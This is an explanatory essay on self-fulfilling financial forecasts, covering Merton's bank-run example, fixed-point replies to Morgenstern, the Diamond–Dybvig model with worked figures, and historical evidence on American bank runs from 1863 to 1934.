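# Bank runs, currency attacks and market reflexivity as forecasts fulfilled by their readers

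## How a published forecast can cause what it predicts

A self-fulfilling forecast is a published forecast that causes the event it predicts, or makes that event much more likely. Most of the well-studied cases come from finance, because the people who read a forecast about a bank, a currency or a share are often the same people whose money determines what happens to it. Economists and sociologists have argued since the 1920s about whether anyone can forecast correctly when the audience reacts to the forecast.

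The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Merton (1948), who illustrated it with an imagined run on a flourishing bank, the Last National Bank, in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and depositors line up to withdraw their savings. The sight of the line brings more depositors, and within two days the bank is finished. Merton stipulates that it was solvent and would have lasted for many years without the rumour.

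According to Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", and that behaviour then "makes the originally false conception come true". Predictions about Halley's comet cannot fulfil themselves in this way because they do not affect the comet's path.

If printing "this bank has a 90% chance of failing" raises the chance to 90%, the sentence is hard to call false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore writes of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief merely reflected the facts. That seems too strict for finance, where a trader can sell a currency knowing that the selling will make it fall.

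### Terms, with one bank as the example

Fundamentals are the underlying condition of a bank, currency, state or firm, apart from what people expect of it. For Millingville's Last National, they include the quality of its loans. A bank is insolvent if it owes more than its assets are worth, and illiquid if it cannot pay what is due now. The Last National was solvent on Wednesday morning, but no bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so the line of depositors made it illiquid. Selling good loans quickly for less than they are worth can then make such a bank insolvent.

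Biggs argues that depositors join a run on a rumour because they lose very little by withdrawing from a sound bank but can lose everything by staying in a failing one, and waiting for better information only adds to the danger. The danger also grows with each withdrawal. Economists call this strategic complementarity, which means that an action benefits each person more when more people take it, as joining a run does once the bank's cash is running down.

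An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by acting differently, given what the others do. Everyone leaving their savings in a sound bank is an equilibrium, because a lone withdrawer gains nothing. If everyone else is running, though, running is the best reply too, and so the panic is also an equilibrium. The bank then has multiple equilibria: the same loans and the same cash are compatible with survival and with collapse, and expectations decide between them. (Diamond and Dybvig turned this into a formal model in 1983.)

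Depositors' expectations may shift because of something unrelated to the bank. Economists call an event a sunspot if it has no bearing on fundamentals but still coordinates what people expect. For example, if every depositor believed that eclipses start bank runs, an eclipse would start one. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) credits the idea to papers by Azariadis in 1981 and by Cass and Shell in 1983.

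A forecast can also be self-defeating, making the event it predicts less likely. For example, a warning of heavy traffic can send drivers to other roads, so that the road stays clear. Merton mentioned this type only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy", although it had been the main problem in discussions of forecasting twenty years earlier.

### Morgenstern's objection

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, published a book on economic forecasting that he had written at Harvard. The Harvard Economic Service was then forecasting business conditions from statistical curves. Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex to follow such regular patterns. According to *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014), his deeper objection was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

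The argument is that a trusted, widely read forecast causes people to buy, sell, hire or hoard, and that these actions change the outcome, so the forecast misses. The forecaster can publish a corrected figure that allows for the reaction, but readers react to each correction too. Morgenstern compared this to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty each trying to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is also guessing. The problem gets worse with more than two people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) write in *Performative Prediction* that Morgenstern thought this distinguished all forecasts of social events from forecasts of natural ones.

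The last step of the argument is weak because an endless chain of corrections can still converge on a number, and a forecaster who knew that number could publish it at the start.

### The replies of 1954

Two papers published in 1954 made the point that a forecast can change the events it predicts. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with prices. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election forecasts, which can lead some voters to back the predicted winner and others to back the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which are not published and so don't affect events, from public ones, which people read. They asked whether a public prediction can change events and still come true.

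Let $p$ be the published forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $R(p)$ be the true value once readers have reacted to $p$. The function $R$ is the reaction function. A consistent forecast is one that is still right after publication, which means that it solves

$$R(p) = p.$$

If $R$ is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump, a solution always exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's argument with a pencil. Draw a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, and draw the diagonal on which the two are equal. The curve $R$ starts somewhere on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends somewhere on the right edge, on or below it. Nobody can draw a line from one edge to the other, inside the square and without lifting the pencil, that misses the diagonal. Wherever the line touches it, the forecast comes true. (For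 forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does the same job.)

An invented example shows how the reply answers Morgenstern's chain of corrections. An agency forecasts the chance of a grain shortage next winter, and importers order more grain the higher the forecast. Suppose that after the agency publishes a forecast $p$, the true chance is $R(p) = 0.9 - 0.5p$. If the agency publishes nothing, importers order nothing extra, and a private forecast of 0.9 is correct. Once it publishes 0.9, importers order more and the true chance falls to 0.45. When it corrects the forecast to 0.45, importers order less and the true chance rises to 0.675. Further corrections give about 0.56 and then 0.62. These values converge to 0.6, the only solution of $p = 0.9 - 0.5p$, so an agency that knows $R$ can publish 0.6 on the first day and be right.

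Being right does not mean having had no influence. Publishing 0.6 cut the risk by a third, from 0.9.

Corrections do not always converge. Suppose that publishing a forecast $p$ changes the probability of the event to $R(p) = 1 - p$. An agency that starts at 0.9 and keeps correcting its forecast will alternate between 0.1 and 0.9, although a forecast of 0.5 would have been correct. Morgenstern was right that naive correction can fail, but a correct public forecast can still exist. To find it, the forecaster has to know a great deal about how readers will react.

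### When three forecasts are all correct

Now let $p$ be the published chance that a bank fails this month, and $R(p)$ its true chance of failing once depositors have seen that figure. Suppose depositors ignore any figure up to 0.3, and the true chance is then 0.05. Above 0.7, nearly all of them withdraw their money, and the true chance is 0.95. Between 0.3 and 0.7, $R$ rises in a straight line. The curve meets the diagonal, where the published and true chances are equal, at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, so the same bank with the same fundamentals has three consistent forecasts.

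The middle crossing is unstable. A forecaster who publishes 0.52 and keeps updating to match the reaction will move to about 0.55, 0.60, 0.73 and then 0.95. Starting from 0.48, the same procedure ends at 0.05. *Coordination Failures and Stackelberg Leadership in Housing Development with Network Effects* (2026) describes the same pattern among property developers and treats the middle crossing as a threshold between the two stable outcomes, not as an outcome to expect.

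$R$ can cross the diagonal three times only if, over some range, one extra point of announced risk $p$ produces more than one extra point of real risk. This can happen with depositors because each has more reason to withdraw when others do, which is called strategic complementarity. Grain importers face the opposite incentive, since each order makes the next one less necessary. Their $R$ slopes downwards, so it can cross the diagonal only once.

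The reply to Morgenstern succeeds, but it leaves a different problem, which is that more than one forecast can prove correct once published. A forecaster who publishes 0.05 will be right, and so will one who publishes 0.95, so the bank's survival depends on which forecast people read. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when investors will also see the answer. Announcing 0.1 or 0.9 makes that number correct, and so does announcing 0.8, though that answer is unstable. Her question gives no grounds for preferring one answer, and Heitzig concludes that choosing among them is an act.

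A population that has settled on one of the solutions may not stay there. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which the true probability of an event is an S-shaped function of people's average belief, and people learn from what they observe while gradually forgetting the past. Belief appears to converge on one solution but occasionally flips to another. It flips at a rate of roughly $\lambda e^{-A/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the speed of forgetting and $A$ is a constant, so flips are extremely rare when people have long memories. If markets behave similarly, decades of calm are weak evidence that only the calm outcome was possible.

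*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* cites Henshel (1995) for the view that the 1954 result rarely applies because real reactions are seldom as continuous as it assumes. When reactions jump, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if importers do nothing until the forecast chance of a shortage reaches 0.5 and then all order at once, the actual chance might be 0.8 for every forecast below 0.5 and 0.2 for every forecast from 0.5 up, so no forecast would be correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, similarly found that in a model of a whole exchange economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that in most cases of self-defeating predictions at least one correct prediction exists.

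Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, deals with the jumps in people's reactions by letting the forecaster randomise. In the grain case, choosing between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.50 by coin toss gives an average forecast of about 0.5 and a shortage half the time. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always efficiently find forecasts that are correct on average in this way, however abruptly people react. Such forecasts may be of little use, because they can be correct in this way and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

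For bank runs, the dispute matters less than it seems. If a gloomier forecast never lowers the risk of a run, the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a consistent forecast exists, even if $R$ jumps. The difficulty with runs is that more than one forecast can be correct.

### Whether the forecast caused the outcome

Suppose a newsletter predicts on Monday that a bank will fail. Depositors read the prediction, and the bank closes on Friday. At least three explanations are consistent with these events.

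Suppose a newsletter predicts that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money, and the bank closes that Friday. The forecast caused the failure only if the bank's loans were good and the bank would still be open without the newsletter. If the regulator had decided the previous weekend to close the bank on Friday, the newsletter changed nothing. If the loans were worthless and nobody outside the bank knew, the newsletter led depositors to leave within a week instead of in the autumn, when the losses would have come out. In that case, it changed the date of the failure and perhaps who got their money back.

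We can test whether a forecast caused an event by considering whether, and when, the event would have happened if the fundamentals had been as they were just before publication but no forecast had appeared. If it would have happened on the same day, the forecast had no effect; if later, the forecast brought it forward; if never, the forecast caused it. Many real cases will fall between these. If a weak bank had a 0.3 chance of failing without the forecast and a 0.9 chance after publication, the effect to measure is the difference of 0.6. Biggs asks instead what would have followed from a different belief. The two tests can give different answers because the absence of a forecast can also affect readers, who may take fright if they expect a monthly report and none appears.

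Nobody can observe what would have happened if a forecast had not been published, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast caused the outcome. The forecaster's record doesn't settle the question, because a consistent forecast is accurate whether it describes the outcome or causes it. Merton called the result a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the course of events as proof of having been right from the start. In Perdomo's statistical version of this point, outcomes can behave exactly as if they came from the forecaster's own probabilities, and an observer would see only a very good predictor. A bank's accounts after a run can also mislead, because being forced to sell loans at low prices can make a sound bank look as if it had been unsound all along. Forecasters also tend to predict the failure of banks that are already weak, which makes the effect of the forecast hard to separate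 from the effect of the weakness.

Biggs reviews ways to test whether a belief caused the outcome it predicted. Experiments give the clearest evidence. Doctors can give a painkiller openly to some patients and secretly, through a drip, to others, and the difference in pain measures the effect of belief alone. In an online music experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the displayed popularity rankings, and the least popular songs gained downloads while the most popular lost them, though the very best gradually climbed back. Nobody can run such a trial on a country's banks, but researchers can sometimes study a real case in which the belief was certainly false. One example is Charles Ponzi's investment scheme of 1920, supposedly based on a trade in postal coupons that Ponzi never attempted. About twenty thousand people invested in July alone, and the later investors' money paid the early investors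 their promised returns.

Economic historians mostly rely on statistics to judge whether bank failures were self-fulfilling. They try to predict each failure from the bank's earlier accounts and from shocks to the economy, and treat self-fulfilment as a plausible explanation for whatever these don't explain. This measure is imperfect because the unexplained part also includes the effects of any weaknesses the accounts didn't record.

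As evidence, Merton compared American bank suspensions before and after the government began to insure deposits. An average of 635 banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after insurance began, the average was 28. We would expect such a drop if fear had been closing sound banks and insurance removed the reason for fear. But the drop may also have had other causes, since other banking laws were passed at the same time, the economy eventually recovered, and several thousand banks, presumably including many of the weakest, had already closed.

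## The Diamond–Dybvig model of a bank run

Merton's story doesn't explain why a sound bank would expose itself to a run when it could refuse to repay people on demand. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gave what is now the standard explanation, that repayment on demand makes deposits worth having but also makes a run possible. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig shared the 2022 Nobel prize in economics with Ben Bernanke, partly for this paper.

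### Why deposits are payable on demand

Banks make long-term loans, which are hard to turn back into cash early. Dybvig (2022), in *Multiple Equilibria*, gives the example of a loan to the developer of a half-completed shopping centre, which nobody will pay much for. Buyers also suspect that a bank selling its loans is selling the bad ones.

Savers don't know when they will need their money. Someone may fall ill, or a friend may need help. Savers can't insure against this as they would against a hurricane, because an insurer can't check who really needs cash.

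*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives an example with 100 savers who have 1 each. They can buy an asset that pays 2 after two periods but only 1 if they sell it after one. The asset carries no other risk. After one period, 25 of the savers will need their money and the other 75 can wait, but nobody knows in advance who will need it early. A saver who buys the asset alone therefore has a one in four chance of getting 1, and otherwise gets 2.

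A bank can offer something in between. It takes in 100, buys the asset, and promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year. If only the 25 who need money withdraw, the bank pays out 25 × 1.28 = 32, so it sells 32 of its 100 units. The other 68 units pay 136 a year later, and each of the 75 who waited gets 136/75, or about 1.81.

This deal pays slightly less on average, about 1.68 per saver instead of 1.75, but savers who dislike risk still prefer it because it pays more when they need the money badly. Diamond measures satisfaction from an amount $c$ by $U(c) = 1 - 1/c$, which means the bank raises a saver's expected satisfaction from 0.375 to 0.391. An early payment of 1.28 is the best the bank can offer such savers. Each 1 it pays early leaves it 2 less to pay later, so it should raise the early payment until an extra unit is worth twice as much to someone withdrawing early as to someone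 waiting. With this $U$, that makes the late payment $\sqrt{2}$ times the early one, and only 1.28 and 1.81 fit both that ratio and the bank's resources.

The bank can do this because it only needs to know how many people will want cash early. A saver alone will need either all of the money early or none of it, but the bank can expect 25 in every 100 depositors to need theirs early. Since it can't tell which 25, it has to let every depositor choose when to withdraw. This works as long as the 75 patient depositors expect each other to wait, because each then prefers 1.81 next year to 1.28 now and leaves the money in.

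### The run and the tipping point

Now suppose every depositor expects all the others to withdraw after one year. Their claims would total 128, but the bank can raise only 100 by selling everything. It pays people in order of arrival, so after paying the first 78 a total of 99.84, it can't pay the 79th in full. The last 22 get almost nothing, as would anyone who had decided to wait. A patient depositor who expects a run therefore does best to join it, so the run is also an equilibrium.

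The bank's assets are sound, and every depositor knows it. If nobody withdrew early, the assets would be worth 200. In a run, the depositors share 100, whereas without one they would have received 168 in total over the two years. Diamond and Dybvig point out that a run leaves depositors worse off than if there had been no bank, since each gets 1 on average, with a real chance of getting nothing, and could have had 1 for certain by holding the asset directly. The economy also loses, because a bank that calls in its loans interrupts its borrowers' projects.

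How many withdrawals does it take before a patient depositor should leave? If a fraction $f$ of all depositors withdraw, the bank sells $1.28f$ of its assets, the rest doubles in value, and those who waited share it. Each of them gets

$$\frac{2\,(1 - 1.28f)}{1 - f}.$$

| Withdrawals after one year | Paid out | Left for those who wait | Each of them gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 136 | 1.81 |
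| 50 | 64 | 72 | 1.44 |
| 56 | 71.68 | 56.64 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 72.96 | 54.08 | 1.26 |
| 75 | 96 | 8 | 0.32 |
| 79 or more | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting stops being worthwhile when this payment falls to 1.28. Setting the payment equal to 1.28 gives $2 - 2.56f = 1.28 - 1.28f$, so $0.72 = 1.28f$ and the tipping point is $f = 0.5625$. A patient depositor should wait if they expect fewer than 56.25 percent of depositors to withdraw, and run if they expect more. Because the 25 who need their money will withdraw in any case, the tipping point is reached when about 42 percent of the patient depositors also withdraw, as the lecture notes *Bank Runs* point out.

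For an asset that pays $a$ if held and a bank that promises $r$ early, the same steps give

$$f^* = \frac{a - r}{r\,(a - 1)}.$$

A more generous early promise lowers the tipping point, which would be 33 percent at a promise of 1.5 and 82 percent at 1.1. At a promise of 1, those who wait always get 2, however many others leave, so nobody has a reason to run. But then the bank gives savers nothing they couldn't get from holding the asset themselves. Diamond and Dybvig conclude that a plain demand deposit either exposes the bank to runs or provides no liquidity.

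### What a forecast does in the model

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast of the number of withdrawals, and every depositor believes it. Any forecast below 56.25 leads to 25 withdrawals, because the patient depositors stay put. Any forecast above it leads to 100. Only two forecasts are both correct and stable, 25 and 100. (Dybvig sets aside a third equilibrium, at the tipping point itself, because it is unstable, like the middle of the three consistent forecasts in the earlier example.)

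So a forecast can cause a run without being accurate. If a newspaper predicted 60 withdrawals, all 100 depositors would withdraw, and the forecast would be wrong even though it caused the run. If it predicted 40, patient depositors would still do better to wait, and only the usual 25 would withdraw.

Forecasters more often publish the chance of a failure than a count of withdrawals. For a rough calculation of the effect, let $p$ be the chance that everybody runs, and suppose that otherwise only the 25 withdraw. A patient depositor who waits gets 1.81 if there is no run and nothing if there is. One who withdraws gets 1.28 if there is no run and, on average, 1 if there is. The average payoffs from waiting and withdrawing are equal when $p$ is about 0.35. If depositors cared only about averages, patient depositors would still wait if they believed a forecast of 0.2, but a believed forecast of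 0.4 would make a run certain. Depositors who dislike risk would withdraw at a lower $p$.

The forecast can have this effect even if it contains no information about the bank. Diamond and Dybvig write that depositors' choice between the two outcomes could depend on a bad earnings report, a run at some other bank, "a negative government forecast, or even sunspots". Once people have deposited their money, "anything that causes them to anticipate a run will lead to a run".

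A run starts only if many depositors' expectations change a lot, so it has to begin with "something that most depositors see (and believe that others see)" (Diamond 2022, *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises*). Economists call such information a public signal. A depositor who reads a gloomy forecast in a private letter, and thinks nobody else has it, still expects 25 withdrawals and does best to wait. If a newspaper prints the same forecast, even depositors who know that it is wrong may run, because they expect other readers to act on it. Correcting the error privately with each depositor wouldn't help much, since each would also have to know that the others had received the correction.

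Diamond concludes from this that a bank is safer if its depositors live in different regions and follow different news, because fewer of them then see any one signal. A large lobby or fast tellers also help by keeping the line off the street, where passers-by would take it for a run. Diamond cites as evidence a study by Schmidt, Timmermann and Wermers of American money market funds in 2008. Funds that served institutions had much larger and faster runs than funds that served small savers, although the two held very similar assets. This fits the theory, since small savers are less likely to see the news that forecasts a run. But institutions also have more at stake and can move money faster, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from shared news.

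Diamond and Dybvig argue that people will still deposit at least part of their wealth in a bank that a sunspot could destroy, if the chance of a run is small enough. Dybvig adds that signals carrying real information can trigger a run just as a sunspot can. Most forecasts of bank failures presumably carry such information.

Diamond and Dybvig assumed that the bank's assets are safe, so in their model a forecast alone can make the bank fail. Dybvig defends the assumption as "a feature, not a bug", since everybody already knew that banks with bad loans can fail, and he and Diamond wanted to show that banks with good loans can fail too. The model shows that a self-fulfilling run is possible, but not how many real runs were self-fulfilling.

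### Remedies that remove the reason to run

Diamond and Dybvig discuss three ways to stop runs. All three change a patient depositor's payoff from waiting rather than correct the forecast, so that waiting is the better choice whatever the newspaper prints. A forecast of 100 withdrawals would then be wrong, because only 25 people would withdraw.

The bank can prevent a run by announcing that it will pay the first 25 people who ask and then suspend withdrawals until the second year. This protects 68 units of the asset from early sale, so everyone who waits gets 1.81 even if all 100 depositors try to withdraw. A patient depositor therefore has no reason to join the line, and the bank never has to turn anyone away. Diamond and Dybvig's formula allows any limit below the tipping point, not only 25. After 50 withdrawals, for example, those who wait still get 1.44, more than the 1.28 paid for withdrawing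 early.

But the bank has to know how many people will really need their money. If 40 people need it in an unusual year and the window closes after 25, the other 15 go without cash when they need it most. Diamond and Dybvig prove that when this number varies unpredictably, no contract that pays people in order of arrival can share the risk as well as the bank could if it knew who needed what. Suspension may even start a run, since depositors who think the window might close will want to get there first. For this reason, Dybvig considers it the worst of the three remedies.

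Deposit insurance is a government promise that every depositor will get the full amount due, 1.28 early or 1.81 late, however many people withdraw. In a full run the bank would owe 128 and have only 100, so the guarantor would have to provide the other 28. A private insurer would need reserves to make that promise credible. A government can instead tax people, including those who have already withdrawn, whereas a bank can't take back money it has paid out. Under the tax that Diamond and Dybvig designed, if more people withdraw than could possibly need to, each of them ends up with only 1 after tax. The tax revenue goes back into the bank, and anyone who waited gets 2. Depositors who can wait always do better by waiting, so no run happens, and in the basic example the government never collects the tax.

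Dybvig thinks deposit insurance is probably the most effective policy, but says it has to cover deposits in full, since a cap leaves large depositors with the same reason to run. Unlike the bank in the example, real banks have managers who choose how much risk to take, and insured depositors have little reason to care what they choose. Diamond and Dybvig therefore expected that insurance would have to come with regulation.

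A central bank can act as a lender of last resort, lending to the bank so that it needn't sell its assets cheaply. Suppose 60 people withdraw and the central bank lends, at no interest, the 44.8 that the bank needs beyond the 32 it planned for. The bank keeps its 68 units, collects 136 in the second year, repays the loan and has 91.2 left for the 40 who waited, or 2.28 each. They get more than the 1.81 they would have received in a calm year, because 35 patient people withdrew early and took only 1.28.

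This works only if depositors are sure the loan will come. If the central bank decides case by case, depositors have to forecast its decision, and Diamond and Dybvig note that doubts alone about its willingness to lend can cause a run. If it has to rescue every bank in trouble, banks have an incentive to take risks together, since all of them will be rescued. Deposit insurance written into law avoids the uncertainty and can repay depositors without protecting the bank's owners and managers from losses.

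### Gorton's objection

If anything can start a run, the theory seems compatible with any outcome, whether a run after bad news, a run after good news or no run for fifty years. The economist Gary Gorton objected in 1988 that the model was untestable. Calomiris and Gorton (1991) later summarised in *The Origins of Banking Panics* the objection that Diamond and Dybvig had not specified how depositors' beliefs form or how they change with anything a researcher can observe.

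Calomiris and Gorton list related complaints. Postlewaite and Vives observed that nobody can show that the deposit contract is the best one without knowing how likely a run is, and the 1.28 in the example is the best promise only if runs never happen. Others asked why the bank must pay in order of arrival, since without that rule it could divide its assets equally and nobody would gain by being early. Finally, banks in some countries offered the same kind of deposit and had no panics, so demand deposits alone can't be enough to produce one.

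Diamond and Dybvig both responded in their Nobel lectures to the criticism that their model can't be tested. Dybvig recalls learning as a student that a model without a unique equilibrium wasn't a real economic model because it couldn't predict. He argues that having several equilibria can be an important finding. If two people try to meet in New York without having agreed on a place, for instance, it would be a mistake to insist on a theory with only one possible meeting point. Diamond gives a more practical reply, that a bank manager or regulator can use the model to see which arrangements are vulnerable to runs and what would protect them, without knowing when a run would come.

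On this reading, the model describes vulnerability to runs without predicting their timing, and its claims about vulnerability can be wrong. It implies that any institution, bank or not, is exposed to runs if it borrows short-term and holds assets it can't sell quickly. Diamond points to the runs on Lehman Brothers and money market funds in 2008 and on the stablecoin Terra in 2022. The model also implies that credible full insurance should stop runs on sound banks, so a run on a sound bank by fully insured depositors who trusted their insurer would count heavily against the model.

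The formula for the tipping point gives a further prediction, about weak banks. Suppose news arrives that the asset in the example will pay only 1.6 instead of 2. The bank can still meet its early promise, and those who wait still get about 1.45 if nobody panics, but the tipping point falls from 56 percent to 42 percent. If the asset will pay less than about 1.41, patient depositors should leave even if they expect all the others to stay, and no panic is needed. We should therefore expect more runs at weak banks even if many runs are self-fulfilling. (Later models with a single equilibrium make this link exact.)

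This answers only part of Gorton's objection. A regulator can use a theory of vulnerability to decide what to insure, but not to establish whether a forecast caused a particular run. Dybvig also concedes that the runs Manju Puri and co-authors have studied in detail don't look much like the model's simple equilibria, though he thinks the basic lessons still hold.

Gorton (1988), in *Banking Panics and Business Cycles*, offered an alternative that specified a trigger. Using data on American panics between 1865 and 1914, he found that a panic occurred whenever a leading indicator of recession reached a certain threshold, and concluded that "panics were not random events".

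## American bank runs, 1863 to 1934: panic or weak banks

Gorton's claim that panics followed signs of recession is part of a long dispute about American bank runs. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that frightened depositors ruined banks that could have survived, and that these failures did much to deepen the Great Depression. Calomiris and Gorton argued in 1991 that panics were a response to bad economic news and caused few of the failures. Calomiris and Joseph Mason found in 2003 that banks' own weaknesses explained failures in the Depression better than panic did.

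Neither side of the debate had a list of bank runs. Officials recorded failures, but nobody recorded the runs that banks survived, so researchers couldn't tell how often a run on a sound bank ended harmlessly. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) compiled a list for *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* by having language models read old newspapers.

### What each theory predicts

A simple model in that paper shows which banks a run could ruin. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has 20 in cash, plus loans that are due to bring in some amount later. If depositors leave it alone, it can repay them as long as the loans bring in at least 80. Now suppose a run forces it to close, and a receiver, who knows the borrowers less well, collects a fifth less than the bank would have. The loans then have to be worth 100 for everyone to be repaid. A bank whose loans are worth between 80 and 100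 is solvent without a run and insolvent with one. In general, for deposits $D$, cash $C$, loans with a face value of $L$ and a fraction $\rho$ lost by closing, the bank is in this position when each unit of loans is worth between

$$\frac{D-C}{L} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{D-C}{(1-\rho)L}.$$

In the Diamond–Dybvig model, any bank in this range can fail for reasons unrelated to its loans. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) modelled depositors who run only when the value of the bank's loans falls below a threshold within the range, so runs hit weak banks, including some that would have survived without a run. In the standard versions of both models, a run always causes the bank to fail, because depositors who knew it would survive would have no reason to run.

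In Gorton's explanation, depositors may run on a sound bank by mistake, because they hear bad news about the economy and can't tell which banks it has hurt. The bank can then show that it is sound and stay open. Many harmless runs on strong banks would therefore favour this explanation.

### Finding 3,984 runs in old newspapers

Most of the newspapers came from the Library of Congress's online collection. Software divided the scanned pages into 372 million articles and searched for words such as "bank" together with "run" or "receiver". A cheap language model then discarded false matches, such as reports about foreign banks and a pun on "a run on the bank". A stronger model extracted each event's bank, place, date and cause from the remaining 801,000 articles.

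Hundreds of articles could cover a single run, so Correia, Luck and Verner grouped the reports about each bank into episodes of up to a year. Models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each classified every episode from up to 25 articles, and the researchers used the majority classification. They counted 3,984 runs from 1863 to 1934. In 1,435 of them the bank stayed open throughout, in 639 it closed temporarily and reopened, and in 1,910 it failed. Another 8,431 banks failed without any reported run.

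Correia and colleagues checked the database against four lists of known events. Two came from historians of banking panics and one from an 1893 trade journal. For the fourth, eight MIT students spent a month searching newspapers and found 271 runs. The database contained about 95 percent of the listed events at national (federally chartered) banks and about 85 percent of the listed runs at all banks. Most omissions occurred because the collection lacked the right article or the list of banks was incomplete.

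These checks measure how many known runs the database catches, not how many of its 3,984 runs were real. The economists say errors by the models were very rare. Deposits give a partial check on whether the runs were real. Failing banks with a reported run lost 5 percentage points more of their deposits just before closing than other failing banks did. The gap is small, and some failures "without runs" probably involved heavy withdrawals that no newspaper described.

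### Which banks had runs, and after what news

The rest of the analysis covers national banks, because their yearly accounts survive. Of the runs, 1,280 were on national banks. In an average year 0.39 percent of national banks had a run, compared with 1.4 percent in crisis years.

A troubled bank's accounts showed little retained profit, few assets it could sell quickly, and a lot of expensive borrowing from lenders other than depositors. Correia and colleagues combined such signs of weakness into a score of each bank's fundamentals, using only data available at the time. About 1.1 percent of banks in the weakest tenth had a run in a given year, compared with under 0.25 percent in the strongest tenth.

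Even so, banks' accounts alone predicted runs rather poorly. A standard measure is the chance that a formula rates a bank about to have a run as riskier than one that isn't, and guessing scores 0.5. The accounts scored 0.69 for all runs, 0.84 for runs that ended in failure and only 0.62 for runs that the bank survived. Adding news about the local and national economy raised the score for survived runs to 0.76. So the runs that banks survived had more to do with economic news than with the banks' own condition.

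Runs were more common after a fall in the stock market or a rise in business failures. The strongest predictor was a run on another bank in the same city, which raised a bank's chance of a run the next year by about 3.5 percentage points, roughly nine times the average rate. In March 1893, for example, a bank in Nashville failed after heavy losses on a cotton firm. People whom a newspaper called "curbstone loungers" predicted that other local banks would fail too, and depositors ran on those banks.

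The kind of news also affected how runs ended. Runs that coincided with a run on another local bank were 14 percentage points less likely than other runs to end in failure. When a state's rate of business failures rose by one percentage point, runs there became about 7 points more likely to end in failure. This makes sense if a run on another bank is often a false alarm, while business failures cause real losses on loans.

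### Which runs ended in failure

A run raised a national bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points, from an average of under 1 percent. Nearly all of these failures came within about a month of the run. The effect depended heavily on the bank's condition before it.

| Type of run | Rise in the chance of failure, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs on national banks | 38 |
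| Runs on the weakest tenth of banks | 59 |
| Runs on the strongest tenth of banks | about 10 |
| Runs caused by false information | 11 |
| Runs caused by false information, strongest third of banks | 0 |

After a run, the strongest banks had about a one in ten chance of failing. Correia and colleagues write that these banks "rarely fail", but that chance is more than ten times the average bank's chance of failing in a year. They treat it as an upper limit on the harm that runs did to healthy banks, since some banks with good accounts were hiding fraud or losses. Runs on strong banks were also uncommon. Multiplying the chance of a run by the chance of failing after one suggests that about one in 4,000 of the strongest banks had a run and failed in a given year, compared with about one in 150 of the weakest.

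The most direct test of the self-fulfilling view uses non-fundamental runs, which are caused by misinformation or confusion rather than by news about the bank or the economy. The models classified 53 runs on national banks as non-fundamental. In 1873, German and Scandinavian newspapers in Minneapolis reported that the city's First National Bank had suspended payments, apparently confusing it with the First National Bank of Memphis. Depositors ran on the Minneapolis bank for three days, but it survived. In 1910, the boxer Jim Jeffries went to a Los Angeles bank to deposit some money. A crowd gathered to look at him, and passers-by mistook it for a run and started a real one.

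About 11 percent of the non-fundamental runs ended with the bank failing, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. In January 1924 a false rumour set off a heavy run on the First National Bank of Clovis, New Mexico. After the bank closed, officials classed all its assets as doubtful, and depositors got back only 29 percent of their money.

### How strong banks survived

Many banks met runs by paying their depositors. During the runs in Chicago in June 1893, the Illinois Trust and Savings Bank hired extra tellers and stayed open until it had paid the last depositor in line, after two in the morning. Other banks had cash delivered where the crowd could see it. Some owners put in their own money, and some banks received loans from other banks. About 28 percent of the national banks that survived a run closed for a time, often while examiners went through the books.

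In May 1884 depositors of the Second National Bank of New York learned that its president, John Eno, had lost $3 million of the bank's money by speculating. Eno's wealthy father covered the loss, but people still ran on the bank. A federal examiner confirmed that the money was there, and by eleven in the morning the bank had posted the examiner's certificate in its front windows. The run had ended by the next day.

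Examining a bank's books narrows the range of loan values at which a run can ruin a solvent bank. Suppose the bank in the earlier example can close, pay 5 percent of the value of its loans to have its books certified, and reopen. It can then survive a run if its loans are worth at least 80/0.95, or about 84. A run can ruin it while it is solvent only if its loans are worth between 80 and 84, instead of between 80 and 100.

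Such help most often came through a clearinghouse, an association that a city's banks used to settle payments with one another. Clearinghouses inspected troubled members and lent to those they judged sound. A run raised a bank's chance of failure by about 29 percentage points in cities with a clearinghouse and 43 points elsewhere. Cities with clearinghouses may have differed in other ways, so the help may not explain the whole gap.

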